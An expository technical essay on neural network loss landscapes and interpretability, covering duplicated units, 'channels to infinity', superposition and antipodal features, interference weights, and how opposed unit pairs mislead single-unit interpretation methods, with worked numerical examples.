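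Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that such copies can halt training. At a critical point, the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimizes) is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights. If the original network is at a critical point, so is the enlarged network, for every value of γ. This is because the gradient for each copy's write weight is the same as for the original unit, and the gradient for its read weights is the original one multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. Since the original gradients are zero, the copies' gradients are too. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues build on this result in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025).

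Whether a network would stay there depends on what happens when the copies separate slightly. Suppose the first copy's read weights shift by (1 − γ)δ and the second's by −γδ. To first order the two effects cancel, and the change in the output is approximately

½·γ(1 − γ)·v·(δ·x)²·σ″(w·x),

where σ″ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the activation function. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside. A separation that raises the loss for copies with the same sign will therefore lower it for copies with opposite signs, and vice versa. Depending on the network, the stable copies can be those that share a sign, those that oppose each other, or neither. They are neither when some separations raise the loss and others lower it.

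Martinelli and colleagues tested how often training ends with exact duplicates by training networks of one to five hidden units, many times each, on a function of two inputs. When the units had no biases, 10% to 30% of the runs did. In the case they examined closely, only copies with the same sign were stable, and networks nudged away from the opposed settings moved to other solutions. Adding biases removed almost all the exact duplicates. Theoretical work they cite suggests that exact duplicates are also very unlikely to be stable in networks with several layers or several outputs.

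Opposed copies rarely stay identical because the update to a unit's read weights is proportional to its write weight. An error that turns one copy's read weights clockwise therefore turns the other's anticlockwise, and the two remain copies only if that update is zero.

Weight decay also discourages opposed pairs. The data always gives two units with identical activations the same update to their write weights, so training on the data alone never changes the gap between those weights. Weight decay makes the gap shrink exponentially. On the table's scale, it moves the pair from a penalty of 5 at γ = 2 towards 0.5 at γ = 0.5, where the copies have equal write weights and are no longer opposed.

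Some groups of copies contribute nothing to the network's output. Units in such a group have the same read weights, and their write weights sum to zero, for instance 3, −1 and −2. The shared read weights can be anything, because whatever the units detect cancels completely. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) includes these groups among the solutions available to a network with spare units. In a group of two, with write weights 3 and −3, the units form a pair that cancels completely, so both are redundant. Weight decay gradually removes such a pair, because shrinking both write weights lowers the penalty and leaves the output unchanged.

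Şimşek and colleagues also show that in the smallest network that can fit the data perfectly, the solutions can be isolated points that differ only in the order of the units. Adding one unit to each layer joins all these points into a single connected set, so a larger network's weights can change considerably without changing its function.

### How two similar units make a gated linear unit

Copies that separate slightly can become useful. The calculation that Martinelli and colleagues give starts with two units whose read weights are w + εΔ and w − εΔ. Here w is the average of the two, Δ is a vector of length 1 pointing from one towards the other, and ε is half the distance between them. Their write weights are v₁ and v₂. It helps to split these into a shared part and an opposed part:

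c = v₁ + v₂ and a = ε(v₁ − v₂),

so that v₁ = c/2 + a/(2ε) and v₂ = c/2 − a/(2ε). If ε is small and a is not, the opposed part is large, and the write weights have opposite signs.

For small ε, a smooth activation function changes almost linearly between the two units:

σ((w ± εΔ)·x) ≈ σ(w·x) ± ε(Δ·x)σ′(w·x),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The shared part of the write weights adds the two activations. Their ε terms cancel, which leaves c·σ(w·x), the contribution of one ordinary unit. The opposed part subtracts them. Now the σ(w·x) terms cancel, and the difference is 2ε(Δ·x)σ′(w·x). Multiplying by a/(2ε) removes ε altogether. Together,

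v₁σ((w + εΔ)·x) + v₂σ((w − εΔ)·x) ≈ c·σ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The error in this approximation is proportional to ε², because all the terms proportional to ε cancel.

The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate, a number that determines how much of it passes. Designers build such units into some networks. Here the linear function is a(Δ·x) and the gate is σ′(w·x). For softplus, the slope is the sigmoid function, the standard gate. With a = 1, c = 0 and Δ·x = 2, the pair contributes about 1.99 when w·x is 5, because the gate is almost fully open, and about 0.01 when w·x is −5, because the gate is almost closed. For tanh, the slope is a bump that is highest at zero, so the gate opens only when w·x is near zero.

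If the two units differ only in their biases, Δ·x is the constant 1, and the pair computes a multiple of σ′(w·x). Two sigmoid units with very close thresholds produce this approximate derivative. In general, Δ can point in any direction, so the pair can respond to a property of the input unrelated to w.

A numerical example shows how little of this is visible in either unit. Two softplus units with c = 1, a = 1 and ε = 0.01 have write weights of 50.5 and −49.5. For an input with w·x = 1 and Δ·x = 2, they contribute about 67.1 and −64.3, for a total of 2.775. If Δ·x changes to −2 while w·x stays at 1, one activation falls only from about 1.33 to 1.30 and the other rises from 1.30 to 1.33, but the total falls to −0.149. Anyone who recorded the units separately would see two nearly identical detectors of w·x and would probably mistake the changes caused by Δ·x for noise.

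The pair isn't redundant, because no single softplus unit can compute the gated term. It still closely resembles a redundant cancelling pair, since its read weights have a cosine near 1 and its write weights are large and opposite in sign. As with the exclusive-or pair, the useful part of the output is what remains after the cancellation.

### Channels to infinity

The approximation improves as ε shrinks, but a smaller ε requires larger write weights. If the ideal function for the task contains a gated linear unit, no finite weights can match it exactly, and the loss can keep falling as v₁ and v₂ diverge to plus and minus infinity. Martinelli and colleagues call these routes "channels to infinity".

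Mathematicians had already shown that targets of this kind exist. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that a network of fixed size can get arbitrarily close to some functions without having a best approximation to them, and that its weights must grow without limit as it gets closer. The derivative of the activation function is an example. In experiments reported in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), networks learning that derivative had an error roughly inversely proportional to the size of their weights. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. They proved that, for several smooth activation functions, the weights either settle at a critical point or diverge while the loss approaches a limit.

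None of this shows that ordinary training finds such routes. Martinelli and colleagues first looked near the lines of duplicated units. They took a trained network with three hidden units, duplicated one of them with γ = 1.5, which gives write weights of 1.5v and −0.5v, and nudged the copies apart. Nudging them in one direction led to an ordinary solution with finite weights, while the other direction led into a channel, where the write weights kept growing in opposite directions and the read weights came together. Far along a channel, almost the only change is that one write weight rises and the other falls, as also happens along a line of duplicates. But the channel is not close to the line, since many other weights change on the way from one to the other.

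They then trained 4,420 small networks from random weights of the usual size, using 50 random starts for each configuration. Most networks had one hidden layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units and the same range of input sizes, and some had two or three hidden layers of four units. The targets were a version of the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley often used to test optimization methods, and random landscapes with four levels of roughness. The networks used smooth activation functions and had biases, which nearly eliminate exact duplicates.

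A network counted as having reached a channel if it met three criteria:

- The overall size of its weights, measured as the length of the vector of all of them, exceeded 1,000.
- At least two units had read weights with a cosine above 0.999.
- More than 90% of the ongoing change in the weights was in the directions that belong to the channel, namely the write weights of the units involved and the directions of their read weights.

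Large weights and a similar pair could occur together by chance, so the third criterion checks that the network is still changing as the theory predicts.

Networks reached channels with substantial probability on every task, and more often when the target was rougher. This fits the explanation that a few smooth units have trouble matching a rough target, and that the slope of an activation function gives them a sharper shape than the function itself. Networks that ended in channels had losses similar to those that ended at ordinary minima, so channels are not simply training failures. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer and sometimes in several at once.

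Some channels involved more than two units. Three nearly identical units can approximate a second derivative, with write weights roughly in the proportions 1, −2 and 1. The middle unit opposes both of the others, so a search for opposed pairs would find only part of the arrangement.

### Why the weights stop growing

In practice the write weights never reach infinity. Training becomes extremely slow because the slope of the loss along a channel falls with the cube of ε, so doubling the gap between the write weights cuts the slope to an eighth. Even with precise numerical solvers, Martinelli and colleagues never got 1/ε above a few hundred by training alone. To go further, they alternated training with jumps that halved ε. The loss kept falling while w, Δ, a and c settled, as expected if the solution lies at infinity. Their proof that it does covers only a simple case with two units and one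 input, where it was also the best solution available.

The finite step size of ordinary training stops the growth earlier. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Large opposite write weights create such curvature because a tiny change in one unit's read weights upsets the cancellation and changes the output greatly. The curvature grows as 1/ε², so ε can't fall much below a value proportional to √η. Making the step size four times smaller lets the write weights grow only about twice as large. In the two-unit example, two standard methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, entered the channel easily but soon got stuck. The point where they got stuck looks like an ordinary flat minimum with finite weights, which may be why these channels went unnoticed.

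Weight decay also halts the growth. The sum of the squared write weights is about 50 at ε = 0.1 in the softplus example and about 5,000 at ε = 0.01, while the remaining gain in accuracy is small. If the loss above its limit is hε² for some constant h, and the penalty is half the sum of squares multiplied by λ, the total is smallest when

ε⁴ = λa²/(4h).

Because of the fourth power, the stopping point isn't very sensitive to λ. Weight decay would have to be 10,000 times weaker for the write weights to grow ten times larger.

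So weight decay affects useful and redundant pairs differently. Opposite signs have no benefit in exact copies, so any amount of weight decay will eventually remove the opposition. They are useful for a pair in a channel, and moderate weight decay leaves that pair with smaller write weights and a cruder version of the gated linear unit. If opposition survives long training with weight decay, that is some evidence that the pair is useful, though training may have stopped before weight decay could remove the opposition.

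### ReLU units and larger networks

ReLU has no slope at zero, where its graph has a corner. With a finite data set these corners create sharp creases in the loss, and training can get stuck in them before it follows a channel. The creases disappear in the limit of infinite data, and Martinelli and colleagues give an example of a ReLU channel for that case. The pair

[ReLU(x₁ + εx₂) − ReLU(x₁)]/ε

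equals x₂ when both units are active and 0 when neither is. With ε = 0.01, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, it is (1.03 − 1)/0.01 = 3. The gate is now a switch that x₁ turns on or off. Only when x₁ is very close to zero can one unit be active without the other, and there the output lies somewhere in between.

ReLU units can also align with no benefit to the network. In their later study, Sandbrink and colleagues analysed two-unit ReLU students learning from two-unit teachers, with no biases and unlimited data, assuming that the write weights adjust instantly. If the teacher's write weights had the same sign, every student succeeded. If they had opposite signs, some students got stuck with both units aligned to the same teacher unit and neither to the other. These students had a redundant unit even though the task requires two, so redundancy in a trained network doesn't show that a smaller network could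 have done the task.

These experiments on channels all used small networks fitted to numerical functions. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, including the fully connected layers of language models, but hadn't yet measured how common they are there. They note that other researchers had already found groups of similar units in large convolutional networks. But similar read weights are only one of the three criteria, and ordinary condensation would also produce them.

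## How opposed units lead to overlapping features

Opposed units often respond to several features each. In some networks the opposition causes this overlap, and in others it corrects for overlap that has a different cause. The simplest example has two features, with values f₁ and f₂, and two units with no activation function:

h₁ = f₁ + f₂, h₂ = f₁ − f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
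| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Both units respond alike to f₁ and oppositely to f₂, so neither unit's activation alone is enough to work out either feature. The next layer can still recover both features exactly, because adding the activations cancels f₂ and subtracting them cancels f₁, which gives f₁ = ½(h₁ + h₂) and f₂ = ½(h₁ − h₂).

Whether these units look opposed depends on the data. Their read weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so their activations are uncorrelated if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the features are uncorrelated but f₂ has four times the variance of f₁, the correlation between the activations is −0.6. It is 0.6 if f₁ has four times the variance of f₂.

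The features overlap even though there are enough units to give each feature its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a code by 45° makes each unit respond to both features but keeps the features' directions at right angles. A feature's direction is the list of its effects on the units. Sum-and-difference coding is such a rotation, apart from a change of scale and sign, and its directions are (1, 1) for f₁ and (1, −1) for f₂.

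If a hidden layer has no activation function, we can rotate its activations and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, without changing the network's output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having no privileged basis, meaning that nothing makes the individual units more significant than other directions. Training from random weights is therefore likely to end at some intermediate angle, where every unit mixes several features.

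### What ReLU does to a mixed code

With ReLU, the choice of units affects what information later layers receive. If h₁ = ReLU(f₁ + f₂) and h₂ = ReLU(f₁ − f₂), the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 2) both give activations of (2, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. If the features are never negative, this kind of overlap occurs whenever f₂ is at least as large as f₁, because h₂ is then zero and h₁ gives only the sum of the features.

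We can restore the missing information by adding a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(f₂ − f₁), as the second edge unit did for the image patch. Its read weights are opposite to those of h₂. The activations are now (2, 0, 0) for the input (1, 1) and (2, 0, 2) for (0, 2). This takes three units, but two would have been enough if each had read a single feature.

A large positive bias would also let a ReLU unit pass on its input. When Elhage and colleagues gave a ReLU hidden layer biases and trained it only to pass on its inputs, the biases became positive and the ReLU had no effect. Without biases, and with features that were often active, many units came to represent one feature each.

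The two rectified units are enough to represent both features if the features never occur together. An input of (f₁, 0) gives activations (h₁, h₂) = (f₁, f₁), and an input of (0, f₂) gives (f₂, 0), so the next layer can compute f₁ as h₂ and f₂ as h₁ − h₂. The harm from overlap depends on how often the features are active at the same time.

### Mixed features in a network with room to spare

Training can produce a network that mixes features even when it has enough room to keep them separate. For example, one small network performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represents each number by waves of two frequencies and combines these representations in a bilinear layer, which multiplies weighted sums of its inputs. Its embedding, the table that turns each input number into a list of activations, has four columns.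 The sine and cosine at each frequency could each have their own column, but every column mixes both frequencies.

Multiplying the embedding by a suitable matrix separates the frequencies. Applying the same matrix to the bilinear layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because the matrix is its own inverse. Many of the bilinear weights, which were all close to 1 or −1, are then zero, and the computation is much easier to read.

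One explanation for these "symmetric mixtures" starts from the loss. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the standard cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct answer's logit pulls further ahead of the others. If weight decay or a similar constraint limits the weights, a code that gets larger logits from the same weights has an advantage. Mixing might provide this, because taking the sum and difference of f₁ and f₂, and then the sum and difference of the results, gives 2f₁ and 2f₂. In matrix form, with

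M = [1 1; 1 −1],

M·M is twice the identity matrix, although no weight in M is larger than 1.

Weight decay doesn't favour M, however. The squares of its four weights add up to 4. A network that keeps the features separate and multiplies each by √2 in both layers also doubles the features, and the squares of its weights in each layer add up to 2 + 2 = 4. Both networks therefore have the same logits and penalty. This holds for any number of features, because rotations never change a sum of squares. Scaling the activations to a fixed length, as many networks do, doesn't favour mixing either, because rotations preserve length.

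The two codes do differ under other limits on the weights. The table shows how much two layers can amplify both features under three limits.

| Limit on each layer | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights at most 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights at most 4 | 4 | 2 |
| No single weight larger than 1 | 1 | 2 |

Mixing features across hidden units has an advantage only when the size of each individual weight is capped. This advantage grows with the number of features. For example, a suitable four-by-four matrix of 1s and −1s amplifies four features fourfold. Ordinary training has no explicit cap, but the Adam optimizer roughly limits how much each weight changes per step, which may have a similar effect in a short training run.

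The weights in the modular-addition network are nearly all the same size, which suggests a cap on each weight rather than weight decay alone. Under weight decay alone, any angle of rotation is equally good. A rotation by 20°, for example, would give weights in the proportions 0.94 and 0.34. Features can mix without a cap, since an arbitrary rotation also mixes them.

### Features in opposite directions

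In superposition, features must overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction is not at right angles to at least one other feature's, and a single decoder can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Sum-and-difference coding fails the first condition even though both its units are polysemantic.

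Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that compress a list of features f into a shorter list of activations h and then restore it:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The hidden layer has no activation function, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the same direction is used to store a feature in the hidden layer and to read it back out. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When the features were usually active, the networks stored only as many features as they had hidden dimensions and dropped the least important ones. As the features became sparser (zero more often), the networks stored extra features, at first in antipodal pairs, whose directions are exactly opposite.

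With two features and one hidden unit, an antipodal pair is

h = f₁ − f₂, f̂₁ = ReLU(h), f̂₂ = ReLU(−h).

An input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and an output of (0.8, 0). An input of (0, 0.6) gives h = −0.6 and an output of (0, 0.6). The code fails only when both features are active. For example, an input of (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and an output of (0.2, 0).

Shi and colleagues calculate the error for features that are 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The antipodal code gets both features wrong when both are active, which has probability p², so the total squared error averages 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always returning 0 for the other gives an average error of p. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Returning the second feature's average instead of 0 would lower the second error only to 0.0475. Under this fairer comparison, the antipodal code is better whenever p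 is below one third.

The antipodal code needs the ReLU. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while the antipodal code with ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or about 95% at p = 0.05.

The hidden unit in this code is polysemantic. Its activation rises with one feature and falls with the other, so the opposition first appears within this unit. The two output units have opposite read weights because they read opposite features from it. In this case, the shortage of dimensions causes the features to overlap, and the overlap produces a pair of opposed units in the next layer.

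### Which features end up opposite

Features that share dimensions interfere, meaning one feature's activity changes the value the network reads out for another. If only one feature is active, the output ReLU removes negative interference, so it causes no error. Positive interference produces a false response unless it is small enough for a negative bias to remove. Training therefore favors placing features in opposing directions.

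Exact opposites are one of several arrangements that let features share dimensions. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks used antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, but they also formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In a triangle, three features share two dimensions at angles of 120°, so each points partly against the other two. If only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference completely. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. A pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but neighbouring features are only 72° apart, so they interfere positively.

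Correlations between features affect which ones are paired. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tended to interfere, especially negatively. Features that occur together tended to be at right angles or, if there wasn't enough room for that, close together. In a network with three dimensions and two groups of three co-occurring features, the features often formed three antipodal pairs, each with one feature from each group.

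Prieto and colleagues showed that this account is incomplete when many features are correlated. They compressed 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features formed a circle, which captured the main pattern in the data. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction. Features on opposite sides of the circle also point in opposite directions, but this is because they vary oppositely in the data.

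They then compressed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Related words formed clusters when the hidden layer was small or when training included weight decay. Interference can be useful in these clusters, as when the presence of "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas".

Weight decay favours representing features by their main patterns of correlation, because this needs smaller weights. The squared weights sum to only about one per dimension, compared with about one per feature when features are stored separately enough for ReLU to filter out the interference. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are roughly 1,000 and 10,000. Antipodal pairs are therefore likely when features are sparse and unrelated, but less likely when a network learns strongly correlated features under weight decay.

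### A unit that corrects another unit

Overlap can also lead to opposed units within the same layer. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ReLU hidden units to compute the absolute value of every input. With three inputs and six hidden units, the networks used the arrangement described earlier, with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input. Networks with 100 inputs and 40 hidden units had too few units for this. When the inputs were mostly zero, they still approximated many of the absolute values by using the same unit for several inputs.

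Some units combined two inputs unequally. A unit might compute

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂),

with a write weight of ½ to the first output and 2 to the second. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, then a is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives only ¼ by mistake. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, then a is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive nothing. The unequal weights thus protect the first output at the expense of the second.

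Another unit then inhibits the second output. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁) and has a write weight of −4 to that output. When x₁ is 1, it subtracts the unwanted 4 that the first unit added. A stronger negative weight would also work on this input because the output ReLU sets negative values to 0. When only x₂ is active, the inhibiting unit outputs 0, and the second output still receives the correct value of 1.

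Together, these two units cancel the second output's false response to x₁ and preserve its response to x₂. Deleting the inhibiting unit would bring the false response back. Judged by their weights alone, the units look like a redundant cancelling pair, because their read weights, (2, −½) and (1, 0), have a cosine of 0.97 and their write weights to the second output have opposite signs.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Cracking the code*, found a similar correction in a network trained on a logic task. The network had 16 inputs, 16 ReLU hidden units and one output, and had to return "true" if both inputs in any of eight fixed pairs were on. The training data were 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs on.

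Among the hidden units with positive write weights, the two inputs in a pair had almost identical weights, and several units represented each pair. For example, six units represented the pair of inputs 3 and 11. These groups of units overlapped, and one unit belonged to four of them. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, so the network should return "false" when only those two are on, but two of the positive units still respond.

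A unit with a negative write weight corrects the error. It responds strongly when inputs 3 and 4 are on together, and its negative contribution outweighs the two false responses. Its read weights for the correct pair, 3 and 11, have opposite signs, so it responds only weakly to that pair and the six positive units outweigh it. The unit's opposite read weights therefore let it cancel the false responses of units with opposite write weights without interfering with correct answers.

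### Overlap by accident

The logic network's hidden units overlapped even though it had twice as many of them as pairs to detect, so a shortage of units is not the only possible cause of overlap. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that random initial weights can also produce polysemantic units. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the calculation.

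The network resembles the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden units as features and no biases. Training also penalizes the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty pushes small and large weights towards zero with equal force, while learning to represent a feature strengthens large weights more than small ones. Each feature therefore becomes concentrated on one unit, usually the one to which it had the largest random initial weight.

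Two features can be strongest on the same unit. With m units, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair of features. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of pairs that share a strongest unit is about n²/(2m).

The signs of the two weights determine whether both features stay in the unit. If the signs are the same, activating one feature produces a false response for the other, and training shrinks the weights until at least one feature leaves the unit. If the signs are opposite, activating one feature sends a negative value to the other's output. The ReLU sets that value to zero, so there is no error to correct and both features stay. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic units.

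For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of sizes matched the formula well. Accidental overlap declines only gradually as a layer gets wider, and avoiding it almost entirely would require a number of units comparable to the square of the number of features.

The training data contributed to this result because each example contained exactly one feature, so opposite features never cancelled during training. If features often occurred together, a shared unit would cause errors, and training would favor separating them. The hidden units also had no activation function, so a unit could store one feature as a positive activation and another as a negative one, which a ReLU unit can't do. The report notes that sharing could also be harmless for other reasons, such as when two features never occur in the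 same context and the context shows which one is present.

The report also suggests trying to undo accidental overlap by duplicating the shared unit, reducing the copies' write weights to keep the output unchanged, adding a little noise to the read weights, and continuing training. Each copy might then specialize in one feature. This is the opposite of condensation, where training brings separate units together.

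### Interference weights

When features share dimensions, the connections between features overlap as well. The antipodal pair shows why. The hidden unit carries f₁ − f₂, and if we multiply the weights on either side of it we get a direct weight from each feature to each output:

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From f₁ | 1 | −1 |
| From f₂ | −1 | 1 |

These products are called virtual weights. The two positive ones do what the task requires. The two negative ones exist only because the features share a unit, and without them the network would restore every input perfectly. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and in this example they are as large as the useful ones.

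Their informal note considers two definitions of interference. One compares the virtual weights with those of an ideal network that has enough room for every feature. The other measures how the loss changes when a single virtual weight is removed, and counts the weight as interference if the loss doesn't get worse. They used the second definition to score the weights of a network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. When they trained another network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two.

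A second model had to compute a more complicated function of 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so a simple cutoff couldn't separate them. Opposite features can also share a useful weight. If the task is to double both features in an antipodal pair, represented as h = f₁ − f₂, a single weight of 2 on h is enough, because the outputs are then ReLU(2h) and ReLU(−2h).

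Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a network trained on real text and code. The model had 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a single layer of attention and hidden units. Its parts passed information through a shared list of 256 numbers. To avoid polysemantic units, they replaced the hidden units with a transcoder, a second network that approximates a layer's output using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. There were about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

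They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predicted probabilities. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, the effectiveness is

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is always very unlikely. On an input where s is 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 1.125, but a weight of 6 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores only 0.00018.

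Turner and colleagues found a clear example in how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the correct continuation is "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. It persists because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions" enough that the weight barely matters. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

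Across the whole model, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Many weights were harmful, but their effects were weak, so the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm.

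Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. But about 99 million weights remained, more than 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. So filtering out interference made individual connections easier to understand, but the resulting model was still too large to read in full. Turner and colleagues suspect that making it small enough would require a different choice of features.

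In the same model, one transcoder feature was active on line breaks, yet its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, and the two contributions varied in almost exactly opposite ways (slope −0.993), so their sum was nearly constant. The cancelling pair here consists of two paths through the network instead of two units, and someone looking only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

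These experiments show that overlap leaves harmful connections in a real language model, and that other connections can keep the harmful ones from affecting its output. Because the experiments scored individual weights, they don't show how often a trained language model uses opposed units to suppress interference.

### Which way causation runs

Adding more units would affect the overlap differently depending on its cause.

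| Case | Cause and effect | With more units |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | The computation needs units that read u + v and u − v, so both units respond to both inputs | The overlap can remain |
| Mixed code without an activation function | One rotation produces both the overlap and the opposite responses | The overlap can remain |
| Features in opposite directions | A shortage of dimensions causes overlap, which gives the next layer opposite read weights | The overlap can disappear |
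| Inhibition in the absolute-value network | Overlap causes false responses, which an opposed unit suppresses | The correction becomes unnecessary |
| Accidental overlap | Random initial weights cause overlap, which lasts if the signs are opposite | The overlap declines gradually |

Opposed units therefore cause overlap only in the multiplication case. In a mixed code, neither the opposition nor the overlap causes the other. In the last three cases, the overlap comes first, or the opposite signs let it persist.

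Accidental and necessary overlap are harder to tell apart in a network that has already been trained. The logic network has room for every pair of inputs, which suggests the overlap is accidental, but groups of units may also make its answers more reliable. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final weights are enough to distinguish the two, or whether one also has to know how the network changed during training.

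## Why opposed pairs mislead interpretation

People usually interpret a hidden unit in one of three ways. They look at the inputs that activate it most, at what its write weights do to the next layer, or at what changes when they ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average. The argument against relying on these methods has four steps:

1. Each method describes one unit at a time.
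2. Such a description explains the unit's role only if that role doesn't depend on other units.
3. In an opposed pair, the role may belong to the difference between the two units, which neither unit shows alone.
4. A description can therefore be accurate about either unit and still be wrong about what it contributes to the network.

The exclusive-or pair and the gated linear unit are examples of the third step, so the argument holds for at least some pairs. How much it matters in practice depends on how common such pairs are in trained networks, and there is little evidence on that.

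### A pair with write weights of +10 and −9

Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 1 for photographs of dogs and 0 for everything else, and the output is the network's score for "dog". A's write weight is +10 and B's is −9, so together they add 1 to the score of a dog photograph.

| Method | Unit A | Unit B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate it most | dogs | dogs | dogs |
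| Effect of its write weights | raises the score by 10 | lowers the score by 9 | raises the score by 1 |
| Change in the score when ablated | −10 | +9 | −1 |
| Attribution | +10 | −9 | +1 |

Attribution, in the last row, is a quick estimate of a unit's effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical version to find the neurons that support a task. This version multiplies the difference between a unit's activations on two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the result changes with the activation. A's activation differs by 1 between a dog photograph and a cat photograph, and its gradient is 10, so its attribution is 10.

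Every entry in the table is correct, but the columns for A and B misrepresent the pair. A and B look like two copies of a dog detector if we judge them by the inputs that activate them, but ablating each one separately makes A look like strong evidence for "dog" and B like strong evidence against it. Both would rank near the top by effect size, although removing both together lowers the score by only 1. B is especially easy to mislabel, because a unit that responds to dogs and lowers the score for "dog" looks like a mistake.

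This pair is redundant, since a single unit with a write weight of 1 could replace it. But a small change makes it useful. Suppose B's activation is only 0.9 for puppies. The pair then adds 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 to the score of a puppy, almost twice as much as for an adult dog. If a and b are the two activations, we can write the pair's contribution as

10a − 9b = ½(a + b) + 9.5(a − b).

The average of the two activations has a weight of 1, and the difference between them has a weight of 9.5. None of the single-unit methods shows these weights. Dogs are still the inputs that activate both units, and ablating A still lowers the score by 10 for every dog. Ablating B raises the score by 8.1 for puppies instead of 9, which looks like a minor variation. So the same descriptions fit a pair the network could do without and a pair that tells puppies from adult dogs.

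Ablating units to their average activation doesn't solve the problem. If half the photographs show dogs, the average activation of the original units is 0.5, and the changes for a dog photograph are −5, +4.5 and −0.5, which are half as large but follow the same pattern.

Measuring accuracy instead of the score can be even more misleading. Suppose A adds 10 to the score, B subtracts 9, and the rest of the network adds 5, for a total of 6. The network answers "dog" whenever the total is above zero. Removing A lowers the total to −4, which makes the answer wrong. The answer stays right if B is removed, which raises the total to 15, or if both are removed, which leaves 5. An experimenter who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that A is necessary, even though the network answers correctly with both units removed.

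### When effects cancel in a sum

Adding up attributions creates the opposite problem. The attributions of A and B sum to 1, which is their true joint effect, but a single unit with an attribution of 1 or a pair with attributions of 100 and −99 would give the same total. A small total can therefore mean that the units have little effect or that their large effects cancel. Adding the absolute values distinguishes these cases, giving 19 for A and B but 1 for the single unit.

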